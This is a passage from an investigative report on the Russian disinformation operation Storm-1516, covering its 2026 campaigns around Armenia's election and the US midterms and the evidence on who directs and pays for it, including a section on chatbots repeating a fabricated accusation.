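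The evidence was much stronger for 18 Armenian-language sites that DFRLab picked at random from a list compiled by CheckFirst. All 18 used short, random-looking image names made from the same unusual selection of letters and digits. None of 43 other Armenian outlets did this. The 18 sites used 16 different designs, so a shared template cannot explain the naming pattern. The sites also shared 476 identical image files, usually under a different name on each site.

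On 13 May 2026, 15 of the sites received the same picture within about 45 minutes. It illustrated an article in which unnamed American journalists accused Pashinyan of "economic terrorism". None of the sites used the old naming pattern from that day on. A single publishing tool supplying all 18 sites would explain both the pattern and its sudden end.

A third group was made up of established Turkish outlets with real audiences, and the same tests showed no meaningful connection for these. More than half of the stories DFRLab analysed first appeared in such outlets, and the operation's accounts on X then cited the stories as "Turkish media reports". DFRLab did not establish that the outlets knew they were helping a Russian operation. The Turkish edition of CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, published two of the stories and soon removed both.

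These methods can show that sites share an operator, but not who that operator is. The researchers chose most of the sites because others had already attributed them to Storm-1516. Finding that the sites share an operator supports that attribution but does not test it independently.

### Was Armenia the main target?

ISD found that Storm-1516 targeted Armenia more than any other country between April 2025 and April 2026. In *All operations on Armenia*, Bodnar and N. (2026) report that ISD has collected roughly 200 of the operation's campaigns since August 2023. More than 30 of them targeted Armenia, all since April 2025. The ranking therefore compares the number of campaigns in a single year, without accounting for their audience or cost. Bodnar and N. describe the data as representative but not exhaustive.

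Armenia's first place also depends on what counts as Storm-1516's work, because ISD tracks the Foundation to Battle Injustice separately. Between December 2025 and March 2026, gnidaproject listed ten Storm-1516 stories about Armenia and 15 about Ukraine. It marked eight of the Ukrainian stories as joint campaigns with the Foundation, and without those, Armenia leads by ten to seven. Armenia led under either definition in April and May, when gnidaproject listed 14 stories about Armenia, nine of them from the second half of May, and eight about Ukraine.

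### Stories for Armenians and stories for foreigners

The intended readers on X were mostly foreign. In DFRLab's sample of 15 campaigns, 91 percent of the posts were in English, and Armenian appeared in only two campaigns. The researchers could identify the country of origin for 224 posts, of which 118 came from the United States and four from Russia. DFRLab concluded that the operation's main aim was to change how outsiders saw Armenia and its leaders.

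That conclusion is based largely on X, but the operators also used other routes to reach Armenians. Marinier and Châtelet found 56 Storm-1516 websites aimed at an Armenian audience. As in Hungary, the operators also bought Facebook ads linking to sites in the local language. gnidaproject found that one page, "Armenia Current Affairs", promoted articles from at least four fake news sites.

The table shows how six of the stories travelled. All the claims are false.

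| Start | Claim | Route to foreign readers | Route to Armenians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | Pashinyan agreed to give up part of Syunik | OdaTV and X | None documented |
| 29 April 2026 | A Turkish company would buy Armenia's public television | A Turkish news site and X | A diaspora group's Instagram account |
| 15 May | Pashinyan groped Emmanuel Macron at a concert | A fabricated video | Two fake news sites and a Facebook advertisement with nearly 500 comments |
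| 22 May | The election commission had software that could alter results | None documented | A fake news site and a Facebook advertisement with over 100 comments |
| 28 May | Armenia would take 250,000 Muslim refugees from the EU | A Turkish news site and X | A fake news site and a Facebook advertisement |
| 28 May | Pashinyan chose ministers to meet EU "diversity requirements" | A copy of *PinkNews*, a British LGBTQ+ news site | None documented |

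The software story was plainly meant for voters, since few foreigners would care how Armenia's election commission worked. The refugee story suited both Armenians and foreigners. It could alarm Armenians about the consequences of EU membership, and it also repeated a familiar theme of the Western far right and had almost 16 million views on X. Comments on the advertisements show that some people noticed them, but nobody has published figures for how many Armenians saw them.

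The television story reached Armenians abroad through GlobalHye, a diaspora group in the United States that opposed Pashinyan. Marinier and Châtelet found that the group had reposted the fabricated video on Instagram. Nothing suggests that it knew where the video came from. GlobalHye was already telling its followers that Pashinyan served Turkish interests, and the story fit that belief.

### Matryoshka and other networks

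Many of the fake news reports about Armenia came from Matryoshka. More than 100 of the roughly 500 Matryoshka posts that Bodnar and N. collected between January and early May 2026 targeted Armenia. They impersonated more than 50 organisations and celebrities, and *Politico* was the media outlet they copied most often. Over two days in April, the operation produced nine videos in which different celebrities seemed to urge Armenians not to let Pashinyan win.

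NewsGuard counted 31 fake reports in one week of May that accused Pashinyan of election fraud and of seeking war with Russia. The Taipei Times attributed them only to a "Russia-linked" campaign. That pace fits Matryoshka much better than Storm-1516, which produced nine known stories about Armenia in the second half of May.

Some videos were hard to attribute to either Matryoshka or Storm-1516. On 22 May a fake Euronews video claimed that Pashinyan had terminal cancer and had assaulted an assistant to his press secretary. Sadek's *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* reported that it had 223,000 views. Matryoshka had already spread a false cancer story, and Storm-1516 published a similar assault story four days after the video, also with Euronews branding. Another video falsely claimed that the government would ban abortion. CivilNet attributed it to Matryoshka,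 and gnidaproject to Storm-1516.

The Foundation to Battle Injustice ran its own campaign, publishing more than a dozen articles about Pashinyan and his circle in the year to April 2026. One post repeating its false claim that he sold human organs to France got more than 5.7 million views. About 50 accounts shared links to both the Foundation's and Storm-1516's stories about Armenia.

Fear of war was a theme of other Russian campaigns well before the election. DFRLab's *Kremlin-origin campaigns target Armenia with ‘Ukrainization’ narrative* (2025) examined two openly coordinated campaigns from January and March 2025, which coincided with a partnership agreement with the United States and the passage of the EU accession law. Their message was that Armenia could become the next Ukraine. The Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian Telegram posts, accused the EU of meddling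 in the election. The Social Design Agency, whose leaked plans included a Wikipedia-like site about Armenia, was also preparing for the vote.

Part of the Russian effort aimed to get votes directly. Two days before the election, DFRLab reported that Evrazia, which had paid Moldovans to post against Maia Sandu, had brought its methods to Armenia. Mika Badalyan, an Armenian activist in Russia who sits on the council of an organisation linked to Ilan Shor, offered to buy tickets for people who wanted to go home to vote. Reuters had reported a Russian plan to bring in 100,000 voters, but gnidaproject thought that number was unrealistic.

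Pro-Russian websites and Telegram channels in Armenia also became more active and strident before the vote. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) found that they worked together while trying to hide their connections, but that Armenian media were resilient to Russian material.

### Warnings, foreign help and the result

Armenia's government, unlike Hungary's, was the target of the stories, so it had good reason to expose them. Pashinyan's office denied the Syunik story, which the state news agency Armenpress linked to Storm-1516. His press secretary also rejected claims by the Foundation and Matryoshka. Armenian fact-checkers, especially fip.am, CivilNet and Factor, did much of the detailed checking, examining many of the stories one by one.

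The Foreign Intelligence Service was more guarded. Its annual report described hybrid attacks on Armenia but did not name the states behind them, according to JAMnews' *Armenia under pressure from hybrid attacks*. The service may have been cautious because Armenia was still formally Russia's ally and depended on it for trade.

On 13 February, Foreign Minister Ararat Mirzoyan asked the EU for a rapid response team to counter Russian disinformation and interference, according to New Dosh's *Armenia has asked the EU for assistance in countering Russian propaganda*. The EU sent a group of experts, PAN.am reported, and set aside €15 million to strengthen Armenia's resilience. The G7 governments monitored the campaign before the vote, but news of their joint findings came in late October, more than four months after the election.

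Platforms took little known action. X suspended the false security-service account, but the clearest other removal was by a publisher, CGTN's Turkish edition. GlobalHye's TikTok account, which was not Storm-1516's, had disappeared by 8 June, the day after the vote, for unknown reasons.

Pashinyan's Civil Contract party won a decisive majority, according to Sahadeo's *Armenia after the 2026 Elections*. CheckFirst reported turnout of nearly 59 percent. In *Noise without effect*, Marinier and Châtelet studied what appeared online and did not measure its influence on voters, though the title fits the result.

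International observers thought that voters had a genuine choice, according to the Council of Europe's *Armenia’s voters were offered a genuine choice despite direct foreign pressure* (2026). They described foreign trade restrictions and security threats meant to help the opposition. Caucasian Knot's *PACE called the Russian interference in the elections in Armenia unprecedented* reported that the Council's parliamentary delegation called the scale of Russian pressure unprecedented for a member state. The delegation also criticised the Armenian election commission for annulling the results at three polling stations.

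Within four days of the vote, Matryoshka had begun a new campaign of fabricated leaks about France and Armenia, according to PanARMENIAN.Net's *Bot network spreads election disinformation* (2026). Russia also increased its sanctions on Armenian goods after the vote. It is less clear whether Storm-1516 almost stopped its activity, as it had in Moldova and Hungary, because both DFRLab's collection of posts and the G7 monitoring ended in June.

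## The United States midterm elections of 2026

Storm-1516 largely left American politics alone after the 2024 election, while its operators targeted Hungary, Armenia, Germany and France. They returned to American politics two weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

Storm-1516 mainly targeted James Talarico, a Democratic state representative running for the Senate in Texas against the Republican Ken Paxton. Researchers think it also fabricated a story about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate in Ohio. A third story, about Troy Jackson in Maine, is harder to attribute.

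### The false accusation against James Talarico

Talarico once taught at a middle school in San Antonio. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted two videos in which a man falsely claimed to be a former pupil whom Talarico had assaulted in 2012. The man used the name of a real former pupil, who said the next day that he was not the person in the videos, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). San Antonio police had no report of an assault, according to *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter.

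Somebody had created the account in September under the same man's name and photograph, so the operators had been preparing for at least three weeks. The account had few followers. Its profile listed a location in the United States, but X warned that it might be connecting through a proxy, which can hide a user's real location.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the videos spread. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About twelve hours later, three X accounts with large followings put one of the videos in new posts. Researchers said all three had spread Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised on X for paid partnerships. Other accounts then pasted the large accounts' posts into replies to politicians and journalists, as "Woke Martin" had done with the Cartier story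 in 2023.

Alethea, a company that investigates online threats, counted roughly 857,000 views for one of the videos within 24 hours. NBC News reported more than 1.3 million for a single post, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The counts may differ because they were taken at different times. Neither shows how many viewers lived in Texas.

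By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. Copies were still online six days later, some with hundreds of shares, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News.

Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October and judged them very likely to be deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). Clemson and ISD also attributed them to the operation. Linvill's main evidence was that the accounts sharing the videos had shared the operation's earlier stories, but he also pointed to the production method, in which AI replaces a real actor's face. The three groups probably examined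 many of the same accounts, so their attributions are not fully independent. However, the videos' timing, plot and method also fit the operation's earlier work.

Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, thought that Russian posts so late in a campaign were meant less to change voters' views than to provoke anger or fear that might affect turnout. The start of early voting would suit that aim, because people could act on their anger the same day.

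### How chatbots repeated the story

The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false accusation when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited web pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt describes the tests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

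A man in a video had accused Talarico, but he was not who he said he was. Answering the question by mentioning the accusation without the man's false identity is worse than not answering.

Brandt attributes the failure to a "data void", a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. In the first hours after a fabrication appears, nearly everything online about it comes from the people spreading it. Search engines have had this problem for years, but their links show readers where a claim comes from, whereas a chatbot restates it in its own words. Brandt wants chatbots to warn users when they have few or poor sources for an answer, as many search engines do.

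Google and Microsoft had announced safeguards for the midterms in September, and Microsoft had acknowledged that election information "changes quickly". Neither company replied to NewsGuard. It is not clear that the operators were trying to influence chatbots, and Brandt thinks they may have benefited by accident. NewsGuard ran its test within a day of the first post, so it doesn't show how long the chatbots kept repeating the claim.

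### Fake local news about Sherrod Brown and Troy Jackson

The video about Brown imitated a report by Cleveland 19, a local television station, and falsely claimed that four former members of Brown's staff had accused him of sexual assault. It used the names and photographs of real people. One of them, a former intern, told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, who is now at Dartmouth College, found signs of AI in the video but called it a "fairly low-tech fake".

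Linvill thought the same network probably made this video and the ones about Talarico, again because of the accounts that shared them. NewsGuard also linked the Brown video to a Russian operation, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026).

A similar clip with the branding of WABI, a television station in Maine, falsely claimed that Jackson had threatened his staff with an axe. The station's manager said WABI had not made or broadcast it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE WABI-TV 5 Video Falsely Claims Troy Jackson Threatened To Cut Staff* (2026). A detection tool rated the audio 99.1 percent likely to be AI-generated. YAC News reported that in both cases the forgers had dubbed synthetic voices over genuine local broadcasts.

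The same outlet attributed the Jackson clip to Storm-1516, but the evidence is weak. A detection score can show how a recording was made, but it can't identify who made it. Lead Stories' weekly summary, as Newsroom America reported it, mentioned a Russian connection for the Brown video but not for the Jackson clip. Short clips with a real broadcaster's logo are also typical of Matryoshka, which had already attacked Jackson in September.

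Local stations suit this kind of forgery because a voter in Maine who distrusts national news may still trust WABI. Both stations disowned the clips before election day.

### What the operators reused from the Walz story

The Talarico videos closely resembled the October 2024 video that falsely accused Tim Walz of abusing a pupil. Both targeted a Democrat who had worked as a teacher, and in both the accuser spoke to the camera under the name of a real person connected with the school where the target had taught. All the claims in the table are false.

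| Feature | Walz, 2024 | Talarico, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First posting | 16 October, 20 days before the election | 20 October, 14 days before the election |
| Borrowed identity | A real man who had attended the school but whom Walz never taught | A real former pupil |
| First account | TheWakeninq, an established distributor | A new account in the supposed accuser's name |
| Supporting material | An invented exchange student and articles on more than 100 of Dougan's sites | A second video of the same man |
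| Experts on the method | Divided between a deepfake and an actor's impersonation | Graphika and Farid both think AI was involved |
| Highest reported views for one post | More than 4.3 million | More than 1.3 million |
| Real man's denial | Within five days | Within one day |
| Federal officials' public response | Blamed Russia after six days | No known public statement naming Russia by the eve of the vote |

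Better AI tools probably helped the operators most with imitating their victim's face. The man whose name they used in 2024 could list physical differences between himself and the person on screen. In 2026, according to YAC News, they used their victim's likeness as well as his name, so a viewer who looked up his photograph might have found a match. The account in his name also made the story more convincing because he seemed to be speaking for himself.

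Despite the improvement, reporters could still contact the real people in the operators' stories. Lead Stories reached the real former pupil within a day.

The fake of Talarico had a more convincing face than the fake of Walz but a smaller known audience. The comparison is rough because Walz, as a vice-presidential candidate, would have interested people in every state, while Talarico was running in only one. The posts about Talarico also disappeared quickly. Still, the drop suggests that the quality of the fake mattered less than who was in it and how long it stayed online.

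AI also gave the 2026 story another way to spread, because chatbots can repeat a claim without anyone publishing an article about it first.

### Celebrity videos and other Russian campaigns

Most of the Russian material that Americans saw in the autumn of 2026 looked different from the Talarico story. In early September the Bot Blocker project, which tracks pro-Russian accounts, warned of videos in which film stars such as Robert De Niro and Julia Roberts seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The project attributed the videos to Matryoshka.

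Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* describes another part of this campaign, from 10 to 14 September. Graphika attributed the material with high confidence to Matryoshka, which it calls Operation Overload, and to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose documented contribution was an article about Germany. The videos made false or unsupported accusations against nine Democratic politicians, including Talarico, Brown and Jackson. Matryoshka targeted these three about a month before the October fabrications, so attributing a later story to Storm-1516 because of its target alone is risky.

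Meduza called the celebrity videos deepfakes, but those that Graphika examined laid text over authentic old footage, which requires hardly any AI. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the campaign made many videos.

Other clips imitated the BBC, CNN and *Politico* and claimed that Democrats planned to falsely blame Russia for interfering in the midterms. Anyone who believed them had a reason to dismiss genuine warnings about Russian fakes.

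Matryoshka's view counts are especially suspect because they don't behave like those of real audiences. Meduza reported that Bloomberg found Matryoshka posts could reach 200,000 views in their first hour and then stop completely, with almost no likes or reposts. This finding is only about Matryoshka, so it does not show that the Talarico videos' views were fake, although bots shared those videos too.

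NPR also reported on Russian messages about Democrats abandoning Israel and on fabricated news reports about corruption. Linvill argued that such operations work by reinforcing what people already believe, because it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything".

### AI advertising by American campaigns

Texans had seen fake versions of Talarico long before October. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign organisation for the Senate, released an advertisement in which an AI-generated Talarico appeared to speak to the camera. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that he had never filmed it. Tuquero reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (2026) that by June a conservative nonprofit had released several AI-generated advertisements that distorted his words and positions.

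Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). About 90 percent of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. Not all were deceptive, and some used AI only in place of stock footage. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose it.

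Storm-1516's spending on its midterm stories is unknown. In 2024 an American influencer admitted taking $100 to post one of its videos. At that price, $187 million would pay for 1.87 million posts.

The Republican committee openly sponsored an advertisement about Talarico's political views, whereas Storm-1516 invented a crime and hid its role in the story. YAC News noted that no published evidence shows contact between the operation and any Republican body. The committee and Storm-1516 targeted the same candidates because those candidates were Democrats in close races.

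Some domestic falsehoods looked much like Russian ones. In the last days of the campaign, a false story spread that dozens of Pennsylvania election workers had admitted destroying Trump's ballots on orders from state officials. The plot was so similar to that of Storm-1516's Bucks County video that a researcher could easily have attributed the story to Russia on that basis alone. Lead Stories traced it to a Facebook page that described itself as a comedian's, and found that other users had copied the story without that label.

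### The closing of federal units

Donald Trump's second administration cut or closed the teams that worked on foreign influence at all three agencies that issued the joint warnings of 2024: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February 2025. She wrote that this would free resources for more urgent work and prevent further abuses of prosecutors' powers. That month CISA put on leave employees who had worked on election disinformation while it reviewed their work. Kristi Noem, the new homeland security secretary, had told senators that such work had taken the agency far from its mission. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she was dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated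 the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. Her office called the centre redundant and said the previous government had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

The State Department had closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of censoring Americans. It dealt mainly with audiences abroad, so its closure mattered less to American voters than the other three decisions.

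The censorship argument applies more to officials' private contacts with social media companies than to the warnings of 2024. Those warnings contained no orders to remove posts, and Republicans in Pennsylvania and Georgia had denounced the same videos.

### Who warned voters in 2026

Intelligence agencies continued to monitor Russian influence operations. In the days before 21 October, they sent Congress a classified assessment. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, had also asked for a briefing from Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the two considered their access better under Clayton.

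On 21 October, the day after the Talarico videos appeared, Warner and Himes told reporters that Russia was again "going after Democrats". According to NPR, they said the classified report showed that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had supported Ukraine. Himes said there was no indication that any country had the capability or intention to interfere with the voting itself.

The lawmakers could not publish the evidence. Warner mentioned Talarico and Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator in Georgia, as targets of fake AI advertisements, but *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026) reports that he was citing news reports. His remarks therefore do not confirm that the intelligence agencies had traced the Talarico videos to Russia.

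The agencies did not comment publicly on that point. The intelligence director's office did not immediately answer Reuters, and CISA did not answer the Associated Press. As of the night before the election, Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, had found no statement by Clayton's office, the FBI or CISA that named Russia. Shalev's newsletter is openly hostile to Trump, but the unanswered questions from Reuters and the Associated Press support the finding.

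Private researchers, journalists and people the operators had impersonated did most of the work of publicly identifying and explaining the false claims instead. Graphika attributed the Talarico videos faster than federal officials had attributed the Walz video two years earlier. Lead Stories joined the Associated Press and five other newsrooms in a project to track false claims about the midterms. Brandt, who explained the chatbots' errors for the Council on Foreign Relations, had directed the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

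The Talarico story was therefore still identified despite the closures, but voters did not get an official statement based on secret intelligence from agencies that worked for both parties. Republican voters can more easily dismiss two Democrats' account of attacks on Democrats, even if it is accurate. The agencies had given advance warnings in 2024. In 2026 the warnings came from researchers, who told NPR that they expected fabrications about voting and ballot counting around election day.

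Warner and Himes also feared that Trump might cite isolated or invented intelligence to dispute a Democratic victory, according to *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026). They asked Clayton and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, to be available on election day. Himes said he could then at least go on television and say that nobody had briefed Congress on any such evidence.

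Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The overall result was no great surprise, since polls that Landay cited on 21 October had given them a national lead in the high single digits to low double digits. National totals cannot show whether the fabrications reduced the vote for Talarico or Brown, because a loss of a few thousand votes in Texas or Ohio would be too small to notice.

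## Who directs and pays for the operation

Governments and researchers agree that Storm-1516 is Russian, but it is less clear who in Russia gives the orders. Evidence links John Mark Dougan to a Moscow think tank, and the think tank to a man whom intelligence documents identify as a GRU officer. Separate evidence points to a Kremlin official.

| Link to Storm-1516 | Kind of tie | Strength |
|---|---|---|
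| Dougan | Ran CopyCop sites that published the stories | Strong for 2023 and 2024, weaker afterwards |
| Center for Geopolitical Expertise, headed by Valery Korovin | Financed Dougan's work | Strong |
| Foundation to Battle Injustice | Shares distributors and campaigns | Strong for cooperation, weak for control |
| Yury Khoroshenky, reportedly of GRU Unit 29155 | Sent Dougan payments and requests | Fairly strong for the payments, moderate for his GRU role |
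| Presidential Administration | Circulated reports on the stories | Moderate |
| Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy chief of staff to Vladimir Putin | Reported oversight | Weak for Storm-1516 itself |

### Dougan and the CopyCop sites

In findings that the SGDSN published in May 2025, VIGINUM considered Dougan's involvement proven. It described the operation as close to the circles of Yevgeny Prigozhin and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, but as only "potentially" coordinated by a Russian intelligence service.

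Much of the evidence against Dougan was technical. In May 2024, a French-language site published a fake interview falsely claiming that Paris had renamed a bridge after the Red Army. The site shared an IP address with at least eleven others linked to him. CopyCop's operators also registered at least seven web addresses that each hosted a single Storm-1516 story. At least three stories appeared on Dougan's Telegram channel. NewsGuard had separately linked 167 sites to him in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*.

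On 10 November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices, which CORRECTIV and The Insider had seen in advance. Bernhard (2026) reports in *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* that an anonymous person gave CORRECTIV access to a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop. It contained chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data, though the source said the set was incomplete. CORRECTIV spot-checked the data and compared it with other information where it could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the data. These checks make a wholesale forgery unlikely but can't rule out that somebody altered or removed individual files.

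The data include a simulation of a program Dougan built to mass-produce articles with AI. Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German summary of the newsroom's findings, reports that the program filled more than 40 sites with thousands of articles. Some posed as American local news outlets, while others were in French, Ukrainian or Swahili. The stored instructions told the AI to write as a "pro-Russian journalist".

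According to a slide from a presentation Dougan gave or prepared in November 2024, 181 sites were launched in May 2024. VIGINUM had noticed that CopyCop began registering new web addresses faster that month, so the slide fits evidence collected long before the hack.

Dougan's role after 2024 is less certain. In *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, gnidaproject describes him as a key contractor from late 2023 until late 2024, but found no clear evidence that he ran websites for the operation from 2025 onwards. It thinks he still helps make the stories, because it recognised his voice in one. A CopyCop site aimed at Moldova in 2025 or France in 2026 may therefore not be Dougan's work.

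### Korovin's think tank

Dugin co-founded the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which Korovin runs. Dougan belongs to a team that Korovin gathers every few weeks in an office in central Moscow. Bernhard traces Dougan's work for the Center back to 2021, when he was getting by as an IT consultant. The Center was planning a new foundation and wanted him to look after its website and live streams.

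According to Hock, the hacked data confirm that the Center financed Dougan's activity. Dougan told CORRECTIV that he works for the Center as an "adviser" but said he had received no money for running DC Weekly.

The sums Dougan received were small. In 2025 he complained of a budget of about $3,000 a month, Faktenfackel reports. In 2022 a friend sent him 70,000 roubles, about $840, so that he could show the Russian immigration authorities enough savings. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), The Insider's account of the hack, concludes that Dougan worked for almost nothing. But his budget may have covered only his own part of the work. The operation also needed money for performers, influencers and sponsored articles, which someone else could have paid for.

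In March 2026, Korovin was still trying to restrain Dougan. When Russia restricted Telegram, Dougan told friends in Moscow that he was almost ready to call on citizens to rise up against censorship. Korovin warned Dougan that he could end up in prison and said they would discuss it when they met.

### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

The shared distributors and joint campaigns are good evidence that the Foundation and Storm-1516 work together, but they don't show that either controls the other.

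Other parts of Prigozhin's former apparatus also helped Storm-1516. VIGINUM found that eleven X accounts and a Facebook page tied to the remains of the Internet Research Agency had spread its stories. Two of the accounts paid to promote a false story about the French police in December 2024. VIGINUM thinks Storm-1516's operators arranged this help, which suggests that the newer operation made requests of the older one. But Storm-1516 has also spread campaigns that the agency's successors started. Help in both directions fits a partnership, or two teams working for the same client, better than a parent organisation and its subsidiary.

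### Khoroshenky and the GRU

The public evidence that military intelligence paid for Dougan's work depends heavily on the identity of Yury Khoroshenky, whom CORRECTIV calls Khoroshevsky. Russian documents obtained by a European intelligence service showed a GRU officer giving Dougan money, according to an October 2024 Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal. The Post identified the officer as Khoroshenky, of Unit 29155.

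VIGINUM gathered more information about Khoroshenky but could not confirm his role. In May 2025 it called him a "potential" officer of the unit and noted that others had publicly accused him of financing and coordinating Storm-1516.

The November 2026 hack strengthened the evidence that Khoroshenky paid Dougan. Hock reports that in 2022 and 2023 Khoroshenky regularly sent Dougan proof of payments for running fake websites. On 24 August 2022 Khoroshenky announced a transfer, and soon afterwards sent a receipt for 108,000 roubles, then worth about €1,500, "for August and the equipment".

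On 19 May 2022 he also sent Dougan two links promoting a debunked conspiracy theory about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and asked him to post them on his Telegram channel. Dougan did so immediately, according to Lyndell.

The hacked data do not prove that Khoroshenky belonged to the GRU. Faktenfackel points out that CORRECTIV relies on the Post for this claim. Lyndell treats the claim as established and describes Khoroshenky's job as a deputy director of the Center as a cover. Without the Post's documents, a receipt from a deputy director would look like an ordinary payment by the Center. The case for GRU funding therefore depends on both the hacked receipts and an identification that came from an intelligence service.

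The receipts are from 2022 and 2023, before the campaign around the American election began. They help explain how Dougan could build and run his sites, but they are too early to show who paid for the Walz or Bucks County videos.

Lyndell also says Dougan became "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU", so some of the money that passed between them may have had nothing to do with fake news, although the August receipt appears to show payment for work.

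The US Treasury made a broader accusation when it announced sanctions, saying that a GRU unit had given the Center and its "U.S.-based facilitators" money and guidance for an AI server and a network of 100 websites. gnidaproject thinks the facilitators were almost certainly Dougan. The server and websites fit him well, but he lives in Russia, not the US.

Dougan has consistently denied working for the Russian government. He told CORRECTIV that he had never accepted money from anyone called Yuri, and that he would gladly take the GRU's money if it offered any. Faktenfackel notes that his denial about Yuri does not rule out payments from the Center or through other people. When NewsGuard asked him about 139 French-language sites, he said he had never heard of them but had "no doubt about the accuracy and quality" of their news, according to Euromaidan Press.

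In private Dougan took the Post's article more seriously, though he also enjoyed the attention. He sent it to his friends and said he loved the photograph. He became convinced that a close friend had leaked the information and considered suing him. His suspicion suggests he thought at least some of the article came from someone who knew about his work, but not that he accepted its claims about the GRU.

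### The Social Design Agency files and the Kremlin

The case for the Kremlin's involvement became stronger in 2026, when files leaked from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger. The agency works for the Presidential Administration, Putin's executive office. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites. Armenia's Fact Investigation Platform first reported on some of them.

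gnidaproject examined what appears to be the same leak. The screenshots come from a chat server whose users included the agency's staff and Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration. Somebody seems to have captured them from her account, which used the name "Kristin Killer".

Zakharova sent a contact called "Edward Bernays" a report on "successes in Armenia", which concerned the false story that Nikol Pashinyan had bought a villa near Marseille. She also sent a report on a campaign accusing Zelensky of corruption. gnidaproject had already attributed both campaigns to Storm-1516. The reports mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" whose posts alone received millions of views, and emphasize debunkings and how many people they reached.

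gnidaproject says that Storm-1516's team "certainly" wrote the reports. That is probably right, because an outsider could count views but would struggle to know which accounts were working with the operation. Still, another contractor or an official could have compiled them from information the team supplied. gnidaproject's broader conclusion is more cautious: the operation's work was "at a minimum" coordinated with Zakharova.

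gnidaproject supports its reading by comparing the files with events. In one message, Bernays proposed ways to cause a scandal over the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference held in Norway in June 2025. His ideas included false claims that delegates from developing countries would be excluded and that there would not be enough room for visitors. That month Storm-1516 instead published a false story about an environmental disaster in a river near the conference site. The shared target suggests coordination, but the different story means that the message was probably not an exact order for what the operators made.

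Bernays may be the link between the Kremlin and the GRU. Most of his available messages with Zakharova concern sabotage meant to attract news coverage in Western countries. The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group in exile, reported that GRU officers led by Denis Smolyaninov had organised similar acts. According to later reports, Smolyaninov heads a department in the GRU service that absorbed Unit 29155. On this basis, gnidaproject considers Bernays highly likely to be connected to the GRU, but nobody has established who he is.

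Zakharova sent the reports on Armenia and Zelensky to Bernays. If the GRU ran Storm-1516 and reported to the Kremlin, he should have been sending them to her. She might have been informing a partner agency about work she supervised, or returning documents that had come from his colleagues by another route.

Zakharova's authority over the Social Design Agency is clearer. After hackers stole the agency's files in 2024, she prepared questions asking its managers whether they worked for foreign intelligence and how the breach had happened. gnidaproject describes no similar exchange between her and Storm-1516's operators.

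The evidence about Kiriyenko also concerns the agency more than Storm-1516. In September 2024 the US Justice Department said in a court filing that the Presidential Administration, and Kiriyenko in particular, directed the companies behind Doppelganger. Western and Ukrainian intelligence officials have described Kremlin oversight of Storm-1516, but the messages gnidaproject discusses involve Zakharova, not Kiriyenko. His position makes it plausible that he is responsible for Storm-1516, but there is little public evidence of what he did.

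### One commander or several patrons?

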